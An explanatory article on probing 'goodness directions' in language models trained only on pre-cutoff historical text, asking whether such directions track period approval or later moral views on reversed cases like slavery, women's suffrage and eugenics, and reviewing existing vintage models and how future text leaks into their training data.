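# Testing goodness directions in language models trained only on historical text

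## What the test asks

A language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict text. As it learns, it comes to process descriptions of good acts differently from descriptions of bad ones, and researchers can measure this difference in the numbers the model computes internally. They usually do this with models trained on the present-day web. This test instead uses a model trained only on text written up to some past date. It checks whether the model processes a practice such as slavery, which most published writing of the time accepted and almost everyone now condemns, more like a good act or a bad one. The purpose is to find out whether the measurement agrees with the moral view of the model's own period or with the view that later replaced it.

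### How a concept becomes a direction

A model starts out with random internal settings. It reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. A training algorithm then compares the prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the settings a little to make that word more probable. After billions of repetitions, the model can write fluently, one likely word after another. Whatever it knows of the world comes from its training text. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* concludes from this that a model cannot write about scientific breakthroughs that have yet to happen. That goes slightly too far, since a model might put old facts together in a new way.

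The model learns moral patterns because they help it predict text, so nobody has to give it a list of right and wrong acts. For example, a sentence that begins "The whole village despised him after he" will more often continue with a theft or a desertion than with a good harvest, and a model that has learned this pattern makes fewer errors.

A language model turns text into a prediction through a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, commonly several thousand. Combinations of these numbers often correspond to something a person could name, though a single number rarely does.

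In a simplified model whose activations contain only two numbers, every text is a point on a graph. A researcher feeds in texts about rescuing a child or returning a lost purse, and their points cluster around (4, 3). Texts about robbery and betrayal cluster around (0, 0). An arrow from the second cluster to the first is a direction, which runs four steps to the right for every three up. To score a new text, the researcher finds its point and measures how far along the arrow it lies, ignoring any distance to the side. A text at (1, 7) is far from the first cluster but gets the same score as a text at (4, 3), because the two points differ only sideways. That difference might reflect the texts' subjects, such as sailors in one and nuns in the other.

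A tool that scores texts in this way is called a probe, and an arrow that separates texts about good acts from texts about bad ones is called a goodness direction. Researchers use contrast pairs to keep other differences from affecting the arrow. These are matched texts that differ in moral quality and little else, such as "She returned the purse" and "She kept the purse".

*Value Entanglement* (2026), a paper on whether models keep different kinds of value apart, gives a simple example of a goodness direction. It uses embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn a whole phrase into one list of numbers. It subtracts the lists for phrases such as "morally wrong" and "ethically depraved" from the lists for phrases such as "morally virtuous" and "ethically scrupulous". The result is a direction from the bad phrases to the good ones. However, somebody chose those phrases, and "goodness"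 is the researchers' name for the direction.

### One source for the text and the labels

Suppose a probe sorts 1,000 new descriptions of acts as good or bad and agrees with human judges on 950 of them. Two explanations would predict this result. The direction the probe uses may represent goodness, meaning whatever makes an act good or bad, such as the harm it does or the consent it lacks. Or it may represent approval, meaning what the writers of the training text tended to praise and blame.

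A result multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by a ratio, which is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the second is true. When today's judges and today's writers condemn the same acts, that ratio is close to 1, so even a probe with 99 percent accuracy would barely change the odds.

The labels and the training text come from the same culture, which makes the directions hard to interpret. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for directions matching the categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns under headings such as care and fairness. It found directions that separate moral content as human annotators had labelled it, and it found that they emerge from next-word prediction on web text alone. This is good evidence that the directions exist, but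 it leaves open what they represent, since the annotators share a culture with the people who wrote the web pages.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) gives a weak hint in favour of approval. It fitted six probes, one for each of six moral foundations, and studied how the resulting directions relate to one another. It found no sign of the grouping that the psychological theory predicts. Instead, the structure "reflects corpus statistics", meaning the patterns of the training text. The paper acknowledges that its check had too little statistical power to rule out the theory's grouping. The patterns of the text could also follow goodness, if people mostly write about it accurately.

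Better labels would not solve the problem. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei note that ground-truth data for moral evaluation are hard to construct because moral frameworks conflict and biases are pervasive. Even an ideal panel of annotators would consist of people alive now. Current moral disputes don't help either. Whether eating meat is good may well differ from whether most people approve of it, but there is no agreed answer to check the probe against.

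### Moving the cutoff date back

The test uses a moral dispute that has since been settled, such as the one over slavery. Researchers train a model from scratch only on text written before a cutoff date, which they choose from a period when most published writing treated slavery as lawful and ordinary. They fit a goodness direction to acts on which that period and the present agree, such as rescuing a drowning man or poisoning a well. They leave slavery out because any label on it would decide the answer in advance. They then give the model a plain description of a man who buys a family at auction and sets them to work, and score it along the direction. The purchase should score near the acceptable acts if the direction represents approval, since the period's consensus accepted it, and near poisoning a well if the direction represents something like harm or consent.

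Slavery is a reversed case, a practice on which the period consensus and the later view disagree. The two explanations differ in their predictions only for reversed cases. The test compares two bodies of human opinion, so treating the later one as a stand-in for goodness requires assuming that opinion on slavery improved.

In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposed building language models trained only on text up to a particular date, which might be 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) credits Evans with the word "vintage" and presents a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. "Period-restricted model" means the same as "vintage model".

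Evans wanted such models mainly for forecasting and invention. A model with a 2019 cutoff has no data on the pandemic, so researchers could give it the early evidence and compare its predictions with what happened next. To study invention, they could use earlier cutoffs and test whether a model that stops in 1989 would come up with the web or quantum computing, or whether one that stops in 1600 would get to Newton's laws or the theory of evolution. Evans also hoped to talk with simulated people from the past, and to measure how surprising an idea such as special relativity is to a model trained on text from just before the idea appeared. Evans warned in the talk that a simulated person of 1700 would over-represent the groups that left diaries and recorded conversations. Evans didn't list the study of moral concepts as a use, but the warning applies there too, because slaveholders left far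 more of the published record than the people they enslaved.

Much of the talk concerns two practical obstacles. The first is that a strong model might need 50 trillion words, more than earlier centuries supply. Evans suggested training a weaker model on clean old text and having it write paraphrases from which a stronger one could learn. The second is leakage, which is information from after the cutoff date reaching the model. Evans thinks leakage can be made very low but not eliminated, because there is "a shadow of the future on past data", meaning that what people store depends on what they care about. This is a problem for a moral test because later generations who admired the abolitionists had a reason to preserve abolitionist pamphlets, so a collection could overstate how common the abolitionist view was even if every date in it were correct.

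Asking a present-day model to answer as a person of 1750 would be far cheaper than training one only on historical text. Evans considered a related idea, a model trained on dated documents from all periods, but regarded it as a complement to true vintage models rather than a replacement, because later knowledge might contaminate its answers. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested imitation directly in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*. When they showed a contemporary model examples of period prose, its output still did not match period style. Further training on such prose produced passages that fooled an automated judge, though human readers could still tell them from authentic ones. These tests measured style, whereas a probe examines activations. The objection to imitation is stronger for activations, since a modern model imitating a person of 1750 has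 still learned from two centuries of writing against slavery.

A similar question in physics has drawn more attention. In IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human. He suggested training a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this into a proposal to test whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

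Early attempts have mostly failed. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on data from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. More often it imitated the phrasing of old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena are connected. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that the failure is structural, because language models lack a mechanism for forming new explanatory premises from scarce data. But 张 also quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who called an AI system's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 a real conceptual advance.

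The moral test requires less of the model than the relativity test. The model does not have to invent abolitionism or argue for it, since the probe only reads how it encodes a sentence about a slave auction. But the moral test's results are harder to check, because astronomers can compare general relativity with what they see in the sky, while researchers have no comparable way to observe which moral view was correct.

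### Archimedes's Chronophone

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) raised the moral question before these models existed. His *Archimedes's Chronophone* imagined a telephone through which someone in the twenty-first century can advise the ancient mathematician Archimedes of Syracuse. The line transmits the speaker's way of thinking instead of their words, so Archimedes hears whatever that way of thinking would have produced in his own culture. If the speaker says that women should have the vote, he hears that Syracuse should install a tyrant of great personal virtue, because the speaker is repeating what their own era regards as wise government, and someone doing the same in Syracuse would recommend the tyrant. A careful philosophical argument for equality before the law becomes an equally careful argument for the privileges of wealthy male landowners, because the speaker built it to reach a conclusion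 they already held.

Slavery illustrates the story's point. People today can easily argue against slavery, but they start from the conclusion. Somebody must once have gone from accepting slavery to rejecting it without setting out to, and a search for anti-slavery arguments cannot explain that change. Yudkowsky wrote, "If you know your desired moral destination, you are already there." A follow-up post, *chronophone motivations* (2007), explains that the exercise is meant to work out which ways of thinking are good to follow when the destination is unknown.

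A direction that represents approval works like looking up the prevailing opinion in the training text. The same procedure scores slavery as bad in a model trained on the present-day web and would score it as acceptable in a model trained on an older library. A direction that represents harm or consent corresponds to a way of thinking that might lead someone in the earlier period to the later view. The rule against aiming for a known answer also applies to the researcher. Someone who keeps swapping contrast pairs until slavery scores as bad has built the modern answer into the probe.

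One reader of the two posts objected that the rationalisations of one age do not correspond uniquely to those of another, so the device could not work even as fiction. This objection does not apply to a period-restricted model, because the researcher fits the direction to the model's own activations and has nothing to translate. Another reader doubted that the Greeks would need a translation at all, since their ancestors had invented forms of democracy and written *Lysistrata*, a comedy in which women force an end to a war. This objection does apply, because a period's writing contains dissent, and some of that dissent will be in the model's training data.

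The test is whether the goodness direction groups slavery with the acts that the period's writers accepted or with robbery and betrayal. The first result would match the period consensus, while the second would match the later view, which never appears as the prevailing opinion in the model's training text.

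## Which reversed moral views can be tested, and from what date

A practice counts as a reversed case only if most of the writing before the cutoff date supports the view that was later rejected. Almost every practice had a critic somewhere, but a single sermon among millions of pages will barely affect what a model learns. A national campaign with its own newspapers could affect it a great deal, so the cutoff should fall before the campaign begins. A cutoff just before the law changed would be too late, because the training text would already include decades of argument for the later view.

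The change must also have been mainly moral. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) looked for old opinion-poll questions that both a model with a 1930 cutoff and people living now could judge. They rejected a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a shift in the answers reflects medical research. The end of witch trials also fails this requirement, because people stopped believing in witches. Someone who still thought a neighbour had killed a child by magic might still want the neighbour punished.

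Slavery meets this condition only in part. Wilson's *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* describes two ancient defences of it. Aristotle thought that nature suited some people to thinking and others to manual labour, and slaveholding societies could not see who else would do the work. Both rest partly on factual claims, so some of the later change in moral views came from people learning that those claims were false.

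### Slavery needs a cutoff before about 1780

Around the year 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached against owning slaves. Opinion at the time, inside and outside the church, overwhelmingly accepted slavery (Huffmaster 2019, *Slavery as Foil*). *The ‘Whole Humanity’* (2009), a study of the sermon, finds no other surviving ancient text that condemns slavery so fiercely. Gregory argued that all humans share one free nature, and that God gave them authority over the earth and the animals but not over one another. He also argued that if God gave the whole earth to every human, anyone who buys a person would have to pay for the whole earth (Breedlove and Fogleman 2024, *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*).

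So a person living in a culture that accepted slavery could reach something close to the later view. Scholars disagree about how close Gregory came. Some read the sermon as mainly an attack on the owner's vanity, though Breedlove and Fogleman think this reading understates what Gregory wrote about freedom. The disagreement hardly affects the test, because the sermon is a few pages of Greek and an English-language collection from before 1780 would almost certainly lack it.

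In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, made the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. They appealed to the Golden Rule and argued that buying a kidnapped person is like buying stolen goods. Mueller's *Protest, 1688* follows the document through the Quaker hierarchy. The monthly meeting passed it to the quarterly meeting, which found it "too great a weight for this meeting to determine", and the yearly meeting declined to give a judgment. The Quakers did not officially denounce slavery until 1776.

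The Germantown protest did not appear in print until 1844, and collections of old text usually go by the date of publication. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), for example, filtered its largest source by a date that for single books is the year of printing. Under that rule, the training data for a model with a 1780 cutoff would not include the protest, even though it was written almost a century before the cutoff.

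The protest also helps to show what the period consensus covered. *Transcription of Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688* begins with the fear people felt at sea when they saw a strange ship, in case it was Turkish and they ended up as slaves in Turkey. The protesters could count on their readers to condemn such enslavement, but most of those readers accepted the enslavement of Africans. If a test sentence doesn't say who is being sold, an eighteenth-century model might therefore treat it as a story about piracy. The sentence would then score as bad even if the direction represented only approval.

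Not every early objector had the enslaved person's interests in mind. In 1696 Cadwalader Morgan, a Quaker minister in Merion, decided against buying a slave. Mueller quotes him worrying that the man might run away or might try to "comitt wickedness" with a woman left at home with him. A count of antislavery texts would include Morgan's, but his text is poor evidence that people of the time were objecting to harm or the lack of consent.

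In 1700 the Boston judge Samuel Sewall wrote *The Selling of Joseph*, the first antislavery tract published in New England. He ranked liberty next to life in value and remarked on "the Uneasiness" of the province's slaves. Printers reissued the tract only once in the eighteenth century and then not again until 1854, according to When and Where in Boston's *The Selling of Joseph*. One copy of the original survives, at the Massachusetts Historical Society.

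Until the middle of the eighteenth century, dissent against slavery took up very little of the printed record. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, began to change that with pamphlets that collected travellers' reports on Africa and the slave trade. He published them from 1759 until his death in 1784, and they were read on both sides of the Atlantic. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780. In Britain, a group committed to ending the slave trade formed in the late 1780s, according to the historian Brown in *Making Sense of Moral Change*. The publisher's summary of his book *Moral Capital* connects the timing to the American Revolution, which gave antislavery organising a legitimacy in Britain that it had never had. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his autobiography in 1789 and sold it on tours around the country.

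Britain and the United States both passed laws against the slave trade in 1807. Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the British Empire, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in the United States in 1865, except as punishment for a crime.

Training text that stops in 1913 or 1930 includes memoirs of abolitionists and histories that treat abolition as a triumph. If a model trained on it scored a slave auction as bad, the score would not be evidence of whether the model's direction represents approval or harm, because both predict that score.

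A cutoff between about 1790 and 1860 is also hard to use, because opinion on slavery then varied by place. In 1837, four years after Parliament voted to abolish slavery, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". A model trained on London books and one trained on Charleston newspapers could learn different views of slavery even with the same cutoff date. A cutoff before about 1780 avoids most of this problem but leaves much less text to train on, since far less English text survives from before 1780 than from the century after it.

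### Women's rights and the vote

Arguments for women's equality also appeared in print long before they were widely accepted. In 1673 François Poulain de la Barre, a French follower of Descartes, published a book arguing that the mind has no sex and that custom explains women's lower position. An English translation came out in 1677. Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* followed in 1792, and John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* in 1869.

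By Mill's time the dispute had moved from a few books into politics. In 1848 a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, demanded the vote for women, and in 1866 Mill presented a petition for it to the British Parliament. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Britain extended it to most women over 30 in 1918 and to women on equal terms with men in 1928. The United States amended its constitution to protect women's right to vote in 1920.

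Cutoffs of 1930 and 1913 are both too late for testing views on women's suffrage. By the end of 1913, women could vote in national elections in New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway, and English-language newspapers had been publishing arguments about suffrage for almost fifty years. Much of that writing still opposed the change, but a model's training text would include long arguments from both sides. A cutoff of about 1860 would be safer.

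Suffrage may be a more practical case than slavery. The largest part of Luo and colleagues' training text comes from between 1800 and 1900, so moving the cutoff back to 1860 for suffrage would remove less text than moving it back to 1780 for slavery. But if the direction represents harm, slavery should produce the clearer score, because a slave auction does terrible harm while a woman casting a vote does nobody any obvious harm.

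"Women's rights" also covers several reversals with different dates. Under English common law a wife's wages belonged to her husband, and Parliament changed this only in 1870, after a campaign that began in the 1850s. A researcher with an 1850 cutoff could therefore test a model with the case of a husband who collects his wife's wages and spends them as he likes. Unlike the voting case, this one involves a loss to a particular person.

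### What a 1930 cutoff can still test

Yakura and colleagues chose twelve topics for their 1930 model. Seven concern sex and family life: birth control, abortion, sex before marriage, interracial marriage, same-sex relations, spanking, and wives who take paid jobs. The other five are the death penalty, euthanasia, police permits for buying guns, women in high office, and the employment of openly gay teachers. They wanted contested topics because they were studying how people today react to the model's opinions.

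The goodness test needs topics on which opinion has reversed and then settled, and several of the twelve don't qualify. People still disagree about capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and spanking. Most Americans have supported gun permits for as long as pollsters have asked about them, so opinion on that topic may never have reversed.

Interracial marriage is probably the best remaining test case. About thirty of the 48 US states banned it in 1930. When the polling company Gallup first asked Americans about it in 1958, 4 percent approved, and by 2021 the figure was 94 percent.

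Views on married women's paid work are also promising to test. In 1936 Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, and about four in five did not. Many schools and government offices at the time dismissed women who married.

Opinion on same-sex relations has changed greatly, but sizeable minorities in Britain and the United States still object, so the later view is less settled. Writing published in the period was also more one-sided than what people thought. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men in about 1785, but it was not published until 1978, so it should not be in the training data of any model with a 1930 cutoff.

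Sex before marriage is a more doubtful test case. Wilson counts a change of moral view as progress only if people would learn something by making it. She thinks that "we" did learn that slavery is wrong, but she finds it hard to see how a society could move from strict sexual rules to relaxed ones by learning, since both systems have advantages. If she is right, today's view of premarital sex is just a newer custom, and a score that matches it would be weak evidence that the direction represents goodness.

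It is hard to find out what people thought in 1930 because Gallup started polling in 1935 and the General Social Survey, the other source that Yakura and colleagues used, started in 1972. They therefore use the oldest available poll as a proxy for the model's own period and treat agreement with it as only a loose check. The oldest poll on abortion, from 1962, covered particular circumstances, so it does not match their general question. Laws, sermons and advice books from before the cutoff are better evidence of the period's views, although they cannot be converted into percentages.

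In each of the remaining topics, writers around 1930 mostly disapproved of something that people now mostly accept, so a 1930 test also needs practices that have gone from acceptance to condemnation. Rape within marriage is one candidate, because English courts did not recognise it as a crime until 1991.

### Three kinds of reversal

The cases fall into three groups by how opinion changed. The dates in the table are rough, and they refer to English-language print except in the case of lending at interest.

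| How opinion moved | Practice | Latest useful cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, then condemned | Slavery | About 1780 |
| Accepted, then condemned | A husband taking his wife's wages | About 1850 |
| Accepted, then condemned | Rape within marriage | 1930 still works |
| Condemned, then accepted | Lending at interest | About 1500 |
| Condemned, then accepted | Women voting | About 1860 |
| Condemned, then accepted | Contraception | About 1870 |
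| Condemned, then accepted | Interracial marriage | 1930 still works |
| Condemned, then accepted | Married women's paid work | 1930, with some dissent |
| Acceptance rose, then fell | Forced sterilisation | 1930 is near the peak |

Whether a view belongs in the first or second group depends partly on wording. "A woman votes" describes an act that people once condemned and now accept, while "an official turns a woman away from the polls" describes one they once accepted and now condemn. Researchers could use both sentences, and a direction that represents either approval or harm should score them in opposite ways.

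Usury originally meant lending money at any interest. The medieval church treated it as a grave sin, and in 1179 a church council denied Christian burial to open usurers. In 1571, England permanently lifted its ban on interest of up to 10 percent. Gregory of Nyssa anticipated later opinion on slavery, but not on morality as a whole, since the sermon that attacks slavery also condemns usury.

Usury is difficult to test. The writing that condemned it is mostly in Latin and from before 1500, and the English word now means charging too much interest. It is also unclear what a harm or consent direction should predict, because a borrower agrees to the loan but may still be ruined by it.

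Contraception shows how quickly a cutoff can become unsuitable for a test. British newspapers covered it widely in 1877, when Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh stood trial for publishing a pamphlet on birth control. In August 1930 the bishops of the Anglican Communion accepted contraception for some married couples, and on 31 December Pope Pius XI issued a letter condemning it. If a model's training text ends in 1930, it stops in the middle of this dispute, so the model's score for contraception would be hard to interpret, whether high or low.

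Eugenics, the programme of improving the human population by controlling who has children, gained support and then lost it. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia by eight votes to one. Critics included G. K. Chesterton, who published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922. Respectable opinion turned against the movement after the Second World War, although several American states kept sterilising people for decades.

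If a direction represents approval, forced sterilisation should score low in a model trained on text up to 1870, higher in one trained on text up to 1930, and low again in a present-day model. If it represents harm or consent, the score should be low in all three. Newer moral opinion also isn't necessarily better. In 1930, many educated people regarded eugenics as the enlightened view that had replaced an ignorant one.

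### Whose consensus the record holds

A model can only learn from people whose words survive in writing. The period consensus in this test is therefore that of people who got into print, which may differ from what most people thought.

The difference between published opinion and what people believed is greatest for slavery. In Jamaica in the 1770s, roughly nine people in ten were enslaved. They are unlikely to have shared the view of slavery found in the island's newspapers, so the published consensus was probably the opinion of a small minority. The first US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790, but the books in English by people who had been enslaved were still few enough to list on one page. Equiano's was published too late for a 1780 cutoff. Phillis Wheatley's poems, published in 1773 while she was still enslaved, would meet that cutoff, but she needed a panel of prominent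 Boston men to vouch that she had written them.

Enslaved people appear in the newspapers of the period, but mostly in other people's words. Slaveholders paid for notices that described a runaway and offered a reward. da Silva Perez and Borenstein set out to search such notices with question-answering software for ways that people who ran away claimed privacy as well as freedom. A historian can read a runaway notice as evidence that somebody refused to be a slave, but a model trained to predict the next word mainly learns how an owner described a loss of property.

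The published consensus is still the right thing to compare the direction with, because a direction that represents approval could only have picked up the approval in the training text. But if the direction scored slavery as acceptable, the score would reflect the views of the people who wrote and printed most of that text, and not necessarily those of the wider population. Many of these writers and printers had money in the trade or knew people who did. Yakura and colleagues warn against taking a model's output for what people of the period believed when the model only extends a partial written record.

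Women published far more than enslaved people did, but they disagreed with one another. In 1889 more than a hundred prominent women, led by the novelist Mary Ward, signed a public appeal against women's suffrage. So even a record that included everyone affected by a practice might favour the later view less clearly than people now expect.

By 1930 many more people could get into print. Black American newspapers had been attacking segregation and lynching for decades, and a collection that included them would contain much dissent on race. Whether a model is trained on any of it depends on which libraries its builders used. Almost 98 percent of the training text that Luo and colleagues assembled comes from books in Harvard's library, with a bias towards American publications. They say that their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

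## Language models trained only on old text

Researchers have trained more than a dozen language models only on text from before 1950, most of them since 2025. The table lists six of them. A parameter is an internal setting that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Model | Released | Text | Parameters | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | April 2026 | English, to the end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
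| TypewriterLM | June 2026 | English, 1700 to 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Announced 2025 | English, to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| GPT-1900 | 2026 | English, before 1900 | 3.29 billion | About 22 billion tokens |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 2025 | London, 1800 to 1875 | 1.22 billion | About 90 gigabytes |
| Lüshi-1840 | October 2026 | Chinese, before 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |

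None of the English models stops early enough to test slavery.

The largest language model trained only on old text is talkie-1930. Levine and colleagues trained it on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. Anyone can download the model, but they did not publish the training text with it. They planned a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, for the summer of 2026, but in September their announcement still described it as a plan. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, about four times what talkie has now.

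Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, the 1913 model, mostly on books from Harvard's library. The rest of its training text includes parliamentary debates and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The model is about half the size of talkie, but Luo and colleagues released its training text too, so researchers can search it for the cause of a strange result.

Ranke-4B is a family of models from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne. Feedbagel's *History-LLMs Project*, a summary of the project's GitHub page, says that the team drew the training text from a collection of 600 billion tokens of time-stamped text. The models' five cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946, would let a researcher follow one practice, such as forced sterilisation, over that period. According to daily.dev, the team intends to release the models and their data, with rules on access to sensitive content.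 A researcher needs the model itself to fit a probe, but in May 2026 the team's Hugging Face page (history-llms) listed no public collections.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is the model whose output came close to the idea of light quanta. AlphaNeural's *gpt1905 d34* describes a related model with a 1905 cutoff, trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. Smaller models are now cheap to make. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes building one with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff for about $80.

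Outside English, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents a Chinese model trained on 12,262 books in 21 hours on a single graphics processor. An English model with a 1780 cutoff would also have a small training corpus, so Lüshi-1840 may be a better guide to what it would be like than talkie is.

### How later text gets in

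A wrong date is the simplest source of leakage. The catalogue for most of TypewriterLM's text gives each item one date, and for a journal or series that can be the year of the first volume. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a later volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the 1913 filter.

The journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, and a volume of it that mentions Martin Luther King and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the training data in the same way. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain that the Act abolished segregation and "expanded freedom of choice". This leak is much worse for a moral test than the one about Czechoslovakia, because writing about the civil rights movement usually contains the later view of segregation as well as the facts.

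Even a book with the right date can contain later text, because editors add prefaces and footnotes to old works and a scan of the reprint includes them. Liu's corpus still has a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. In an English corpus, a modern edition of a pamphlet defending slavery would probably open with an introduction that condemns it.

Libraries and scanning projects also leave traces in old texts. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", shelf marks and donors' names. TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google" in the middle of Victorian prose. Such traces have no moral content, but when they appear in a model's output, they show that the cleaning missed something.

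The last source is the transcription. Nobody published digital text in 1930, so software has to read every page from a scan. Older software makes many errors. For example, talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "Emerald Cit4" instead of "Emerald City". Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learns only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on the same works typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70 percent. Newer software based on language models reads old pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

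In Liu's first attempt, the dating went badly wrong. Most digital collections of old Chinese books give no dates, so Liu assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The writer Liang Qichao died in 1929, but his surname is also the name of a dynasty that ended in 557, so the method dated his collected works to the sixth century. The corpus was supposed to end in 1840, but most of it ended in 1644, with twentieth-century writing scattered through it.

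Liu then had a modern language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sort most of the books by their titles, catalogue entries and first 160 characters. The model supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the corpus. Other rules deleted paragraphs that contained the names of later emperors or modern scholars. A second search for those names found almost nothing, but this only confirmed that the rules had run. Liu then searched for signs of late writing that the rules had not used, and found prefaces from the 1840s, colophons of 1914 and 1921, and at least four whole books that are probably too late. Those four books make up 0.05 percent of the corpus.

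### How researchers measure leakage

One method measures how much a description of an event surprises the model. The less probable the model found a token, the greater the surprise. Researchers express this in bits, where a token with probability *p* counts for −log₂ *p* bits. They add up the bits for the description and divide by its length in bytes, which in English is roughly its number of letters:

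bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ *p* over all tokens) ÷ (number of bytes)

Suppose a description is 10 tokens and 50 bytes long. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/64, each token adds 6 bits, and the surprise is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 bits per byte. If the probability is 1/256, each token adds 8 bits, and the surprise is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 bits per byte.

Talkie's scores are close to these. Luo and colleagues tested the models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 to 1.60. Llama 3.1, a present-day model from Meta, scored roughly the same across the centuries. Levine and colleagues saw a similar rise for talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, which was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

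A rise in a model's surprise after the cutoff shows that most of the later record is missing from its training text, but not that all of it is, since a few leaked books would hardly change an average over hundreds of events. The rise also may not locate the cutoff. Liu scored Lüshi-1840 on a history written after 1911 and divided its surprise by that of a modern model, because some passages are harder to predict than others. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, but it began to climb before 1840 because the court chronicles that supply much of the corpus for that period end in 1820.

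To check this explanation, Liu trained smaller models. One used the same text as Lüshi-1840, and another used that text plus later court records and some later books, which added only 2.7 percent. The two models had almost the same surprisal for events in every decade up to the 1810s. From the 1820s, when the added records begin, surprisal was higher for the model trained without them. So the measure depends on which sources a model was trained on. Liu concludes that none of the tests would detect the late material still in the corpus.

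The other method is to ask the models directly about later events. Luo and colleagues asked each model 1,744 questions, and a modern model graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and something true that was not in the question, while the looser standard did not require the year.

| Model | Recall of earlier events, strict | Recall of earlier events, loose | Recall of later events, strict | Recall of later events, loose |
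|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low figures for later events are only weak evidence against leakage. TimeCapsuleLLM shows no leakage, but it also recalls almost nothing from its own period, so it would recall little of any later text that had leaked into its training data.

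Talkie shows no leakage under the strict standard either, yet its training data plainly included some later text. Levine and colleagues published an exchange in which someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936. The reply was Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was elected in 1932, with a list of three laws from the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters already contained this information. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The later text got past a filter that Levine and colleagues had built to find documents containing phrases too modern for 1930.

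Leaked moral views are harder to find than leaked facts. A 1955 essay defending a wife's right to keep her job might mention no events and use no new words, so it would pass a filter for anachronisms, and asking the model about dates would not reveal it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss social values from after 1913, because finding them requires getting the model to give particular answers and judging each one.

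Leaked text will mostly push a score on the goodness test towards the later view. Leakage is therefore an unlikely explanation if the score matches the period's view. If the score matches the later view, the researcher has to show that leaked text did not cause this, and recall rates like those in the table are not enough evidence.

### What post-training adds

A model that has been trained only to continue text is called a base model. If it is given a question, it may produce three more questions, as in an old examination paper. To get answers from it, researchers train it further on examples of questions and good replies, which are usually written by people alive now or by modern models.

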